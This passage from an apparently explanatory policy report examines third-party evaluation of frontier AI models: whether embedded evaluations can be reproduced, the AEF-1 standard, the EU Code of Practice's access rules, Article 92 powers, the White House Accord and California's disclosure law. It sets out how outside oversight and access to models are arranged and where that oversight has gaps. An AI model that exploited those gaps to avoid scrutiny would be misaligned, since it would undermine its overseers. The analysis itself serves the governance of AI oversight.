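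Outsiders can repeat much of CAISI's work on DeepSeek's open weights, but they cannot repeat an embedded evaluation. To check Apollo's report on OpenAI, they would need the same checkpoints, records and permissions that Apollo had, and OpenAI may have redacted the evidence behind the conclusions. The four organisations in OpenAI's first phase also work on largely different questions, so they will seldom check one another's answers. The reviewers of Anthropic's August risk report covered separate topics too, with METR reviewing the chapters on misalignment and automated research and SecureBio reviewing the one on chemical and biological weapons.

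A developer could let a second evaluator study the same question without seeing the first one's conclusions. That would take more staff time and add another possible source of leaks. None of the agreements announced in October and November provides for it.

### Terms the evaluators want

Evaluators have tried to agree on conditions among themselves so that companies cannot play them off against each other. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions of independence, access and transparency for outside assessments. A public letter in September 2026 went further on some points, calling for evaluators to control their own findings, for broad access to AI companies and for protection against retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

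A shared standard gives an evaluator grounds to refuse a bad contract, and lets readers ask whether a published evaluation met it. The standard works only if evaluators are willing to turn work down. But a developer can still go to an organisation that has not adopted it, or skip outside testing, unless a law or regulator prevents this.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has gone furthest toward requiring outside access. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, but does not itself require them to let outsiders do the testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains the requirements in more detail. Developers can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security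 chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter covers access before and after release. Before release, signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. Two exceptions weaken this. A signatory can skip outside testing if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty. The second exception could matter in biology, where few organisations have the necessary expertise and security.

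The Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Developers who gave evaluators less time did not necessarily break the Code, because the figure is a guide and some tests need less.

After release, signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to its chain of thought. They should also provide the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Signatories may offer this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They have to publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They must not train their models on the evaluators' questions or the answers without permission, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing and disclosure.

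Under these provisions, someone reproducing a result would not have to pay for a customer account and would avoid most of the refusals, though evaluators still cannot check whether the developer has trained on the questions. The Code makes the choice of evaluators more transparent, but the developer still chooses them by its own criteria.

The Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what evaluators should be able to do with a model. Under its glossary, appropriate measures can rest on best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond the state of the art. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels to these standards, with AL1 as best practice, AL2 as the state of the art and AL3 as the more innovative standard.

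The mapping is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation. AL1 closely matches the Code's explicit wording, since it includes helpful-only variants and at least 20 business days. AL2 and AL3 depend more on inference. A developer could argue that a particular test doesn't need fine-tuning or access to activations, because under the glossary an appropriate measure must also be suitable and necessary for its purpose. An evaluator could reply that checking a claim that a model cannot do something does require fine-tuning if the model's weights might be stolen. Under this mapping, the obligation would also grow over time, because techniques that are innovative today may later become best practice. Charnock and colleagues accept that the standards may change.

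### Access the Commission can demand

Outside evaluators cannot sue a developer for failing to follow the Code. The European Commission, through its AI Office, can evaluate general-purpose models itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, a power it could begin to use in August 2026. It can do so to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the documents the developer has supplied are not enough. It can also do so to investigate serious EU-wide risks, particularly after a warning from the independent scientists who advise the Commission.

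The Commission may request access to the model through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue with the developer about internal tests and safeguards. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

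Article 92 thus lets an outsider get access to a closed model even if the company is unwilling. It mentions source code but not weights, activations, fine-tuning or variants without safeguards. "Further appropriate technical means" could cover all of these, but a developer could contest that reading in court. The Commission could learn little about what a model can do from source code without the weights.

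The power belongs to the Commission rather than to researchers in general, but the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation for it. An organisation such as SecureBio could therefore, in principle, test a model whose developer had never invited it. Under the Act, the Commission must adopt implementing rules that set out how it selects these experts and the detailed conditions of an evaluation. The Act also requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, so the public might learn the conclusion of such a test but little of the evidence.

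### Commitments and disclosure in the United States

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has broad support from American companies but little legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Its four measures include independent evaluation, but Reuters notes that the Accord does not specify how to carry it out. It therefore gives evaluators no particular kind of access, no minimum testing period and no right to publish. OpenAI says its commitment under the Accord allows independent assessments of its safety controls. Such assessments need not test what the model can do without those controls.

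The Accord also has no enforcement mechanism, according to TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. About a month after the signing, scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called voluntary commitments insufficient. They proposed a new body to set security standards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with both men, declined to sign the appeal and attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering mistakes. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, thinks the AI Act is enough to manage the risk from uncontrolled systems.

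Governments can restrict outside testing as well as demand it. TVN24 reports that the Trump administration had blocked American companies from passing models to AISI in Britain, and lifted the block in the same period. While the block lasted, an American developer willing to give AISI early access would have needed its government's consent.

State law has so far done more to make companies describe outside testing than to give testers access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators took part in the assessment. The Act does not require developers to give evaluators a helpful-only model, fine-tuning, access to weights or any minimum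 testing time. A developer that gave outsiders no access to its model could apparently comply with the reporting rule by stating that no third party had taken part.
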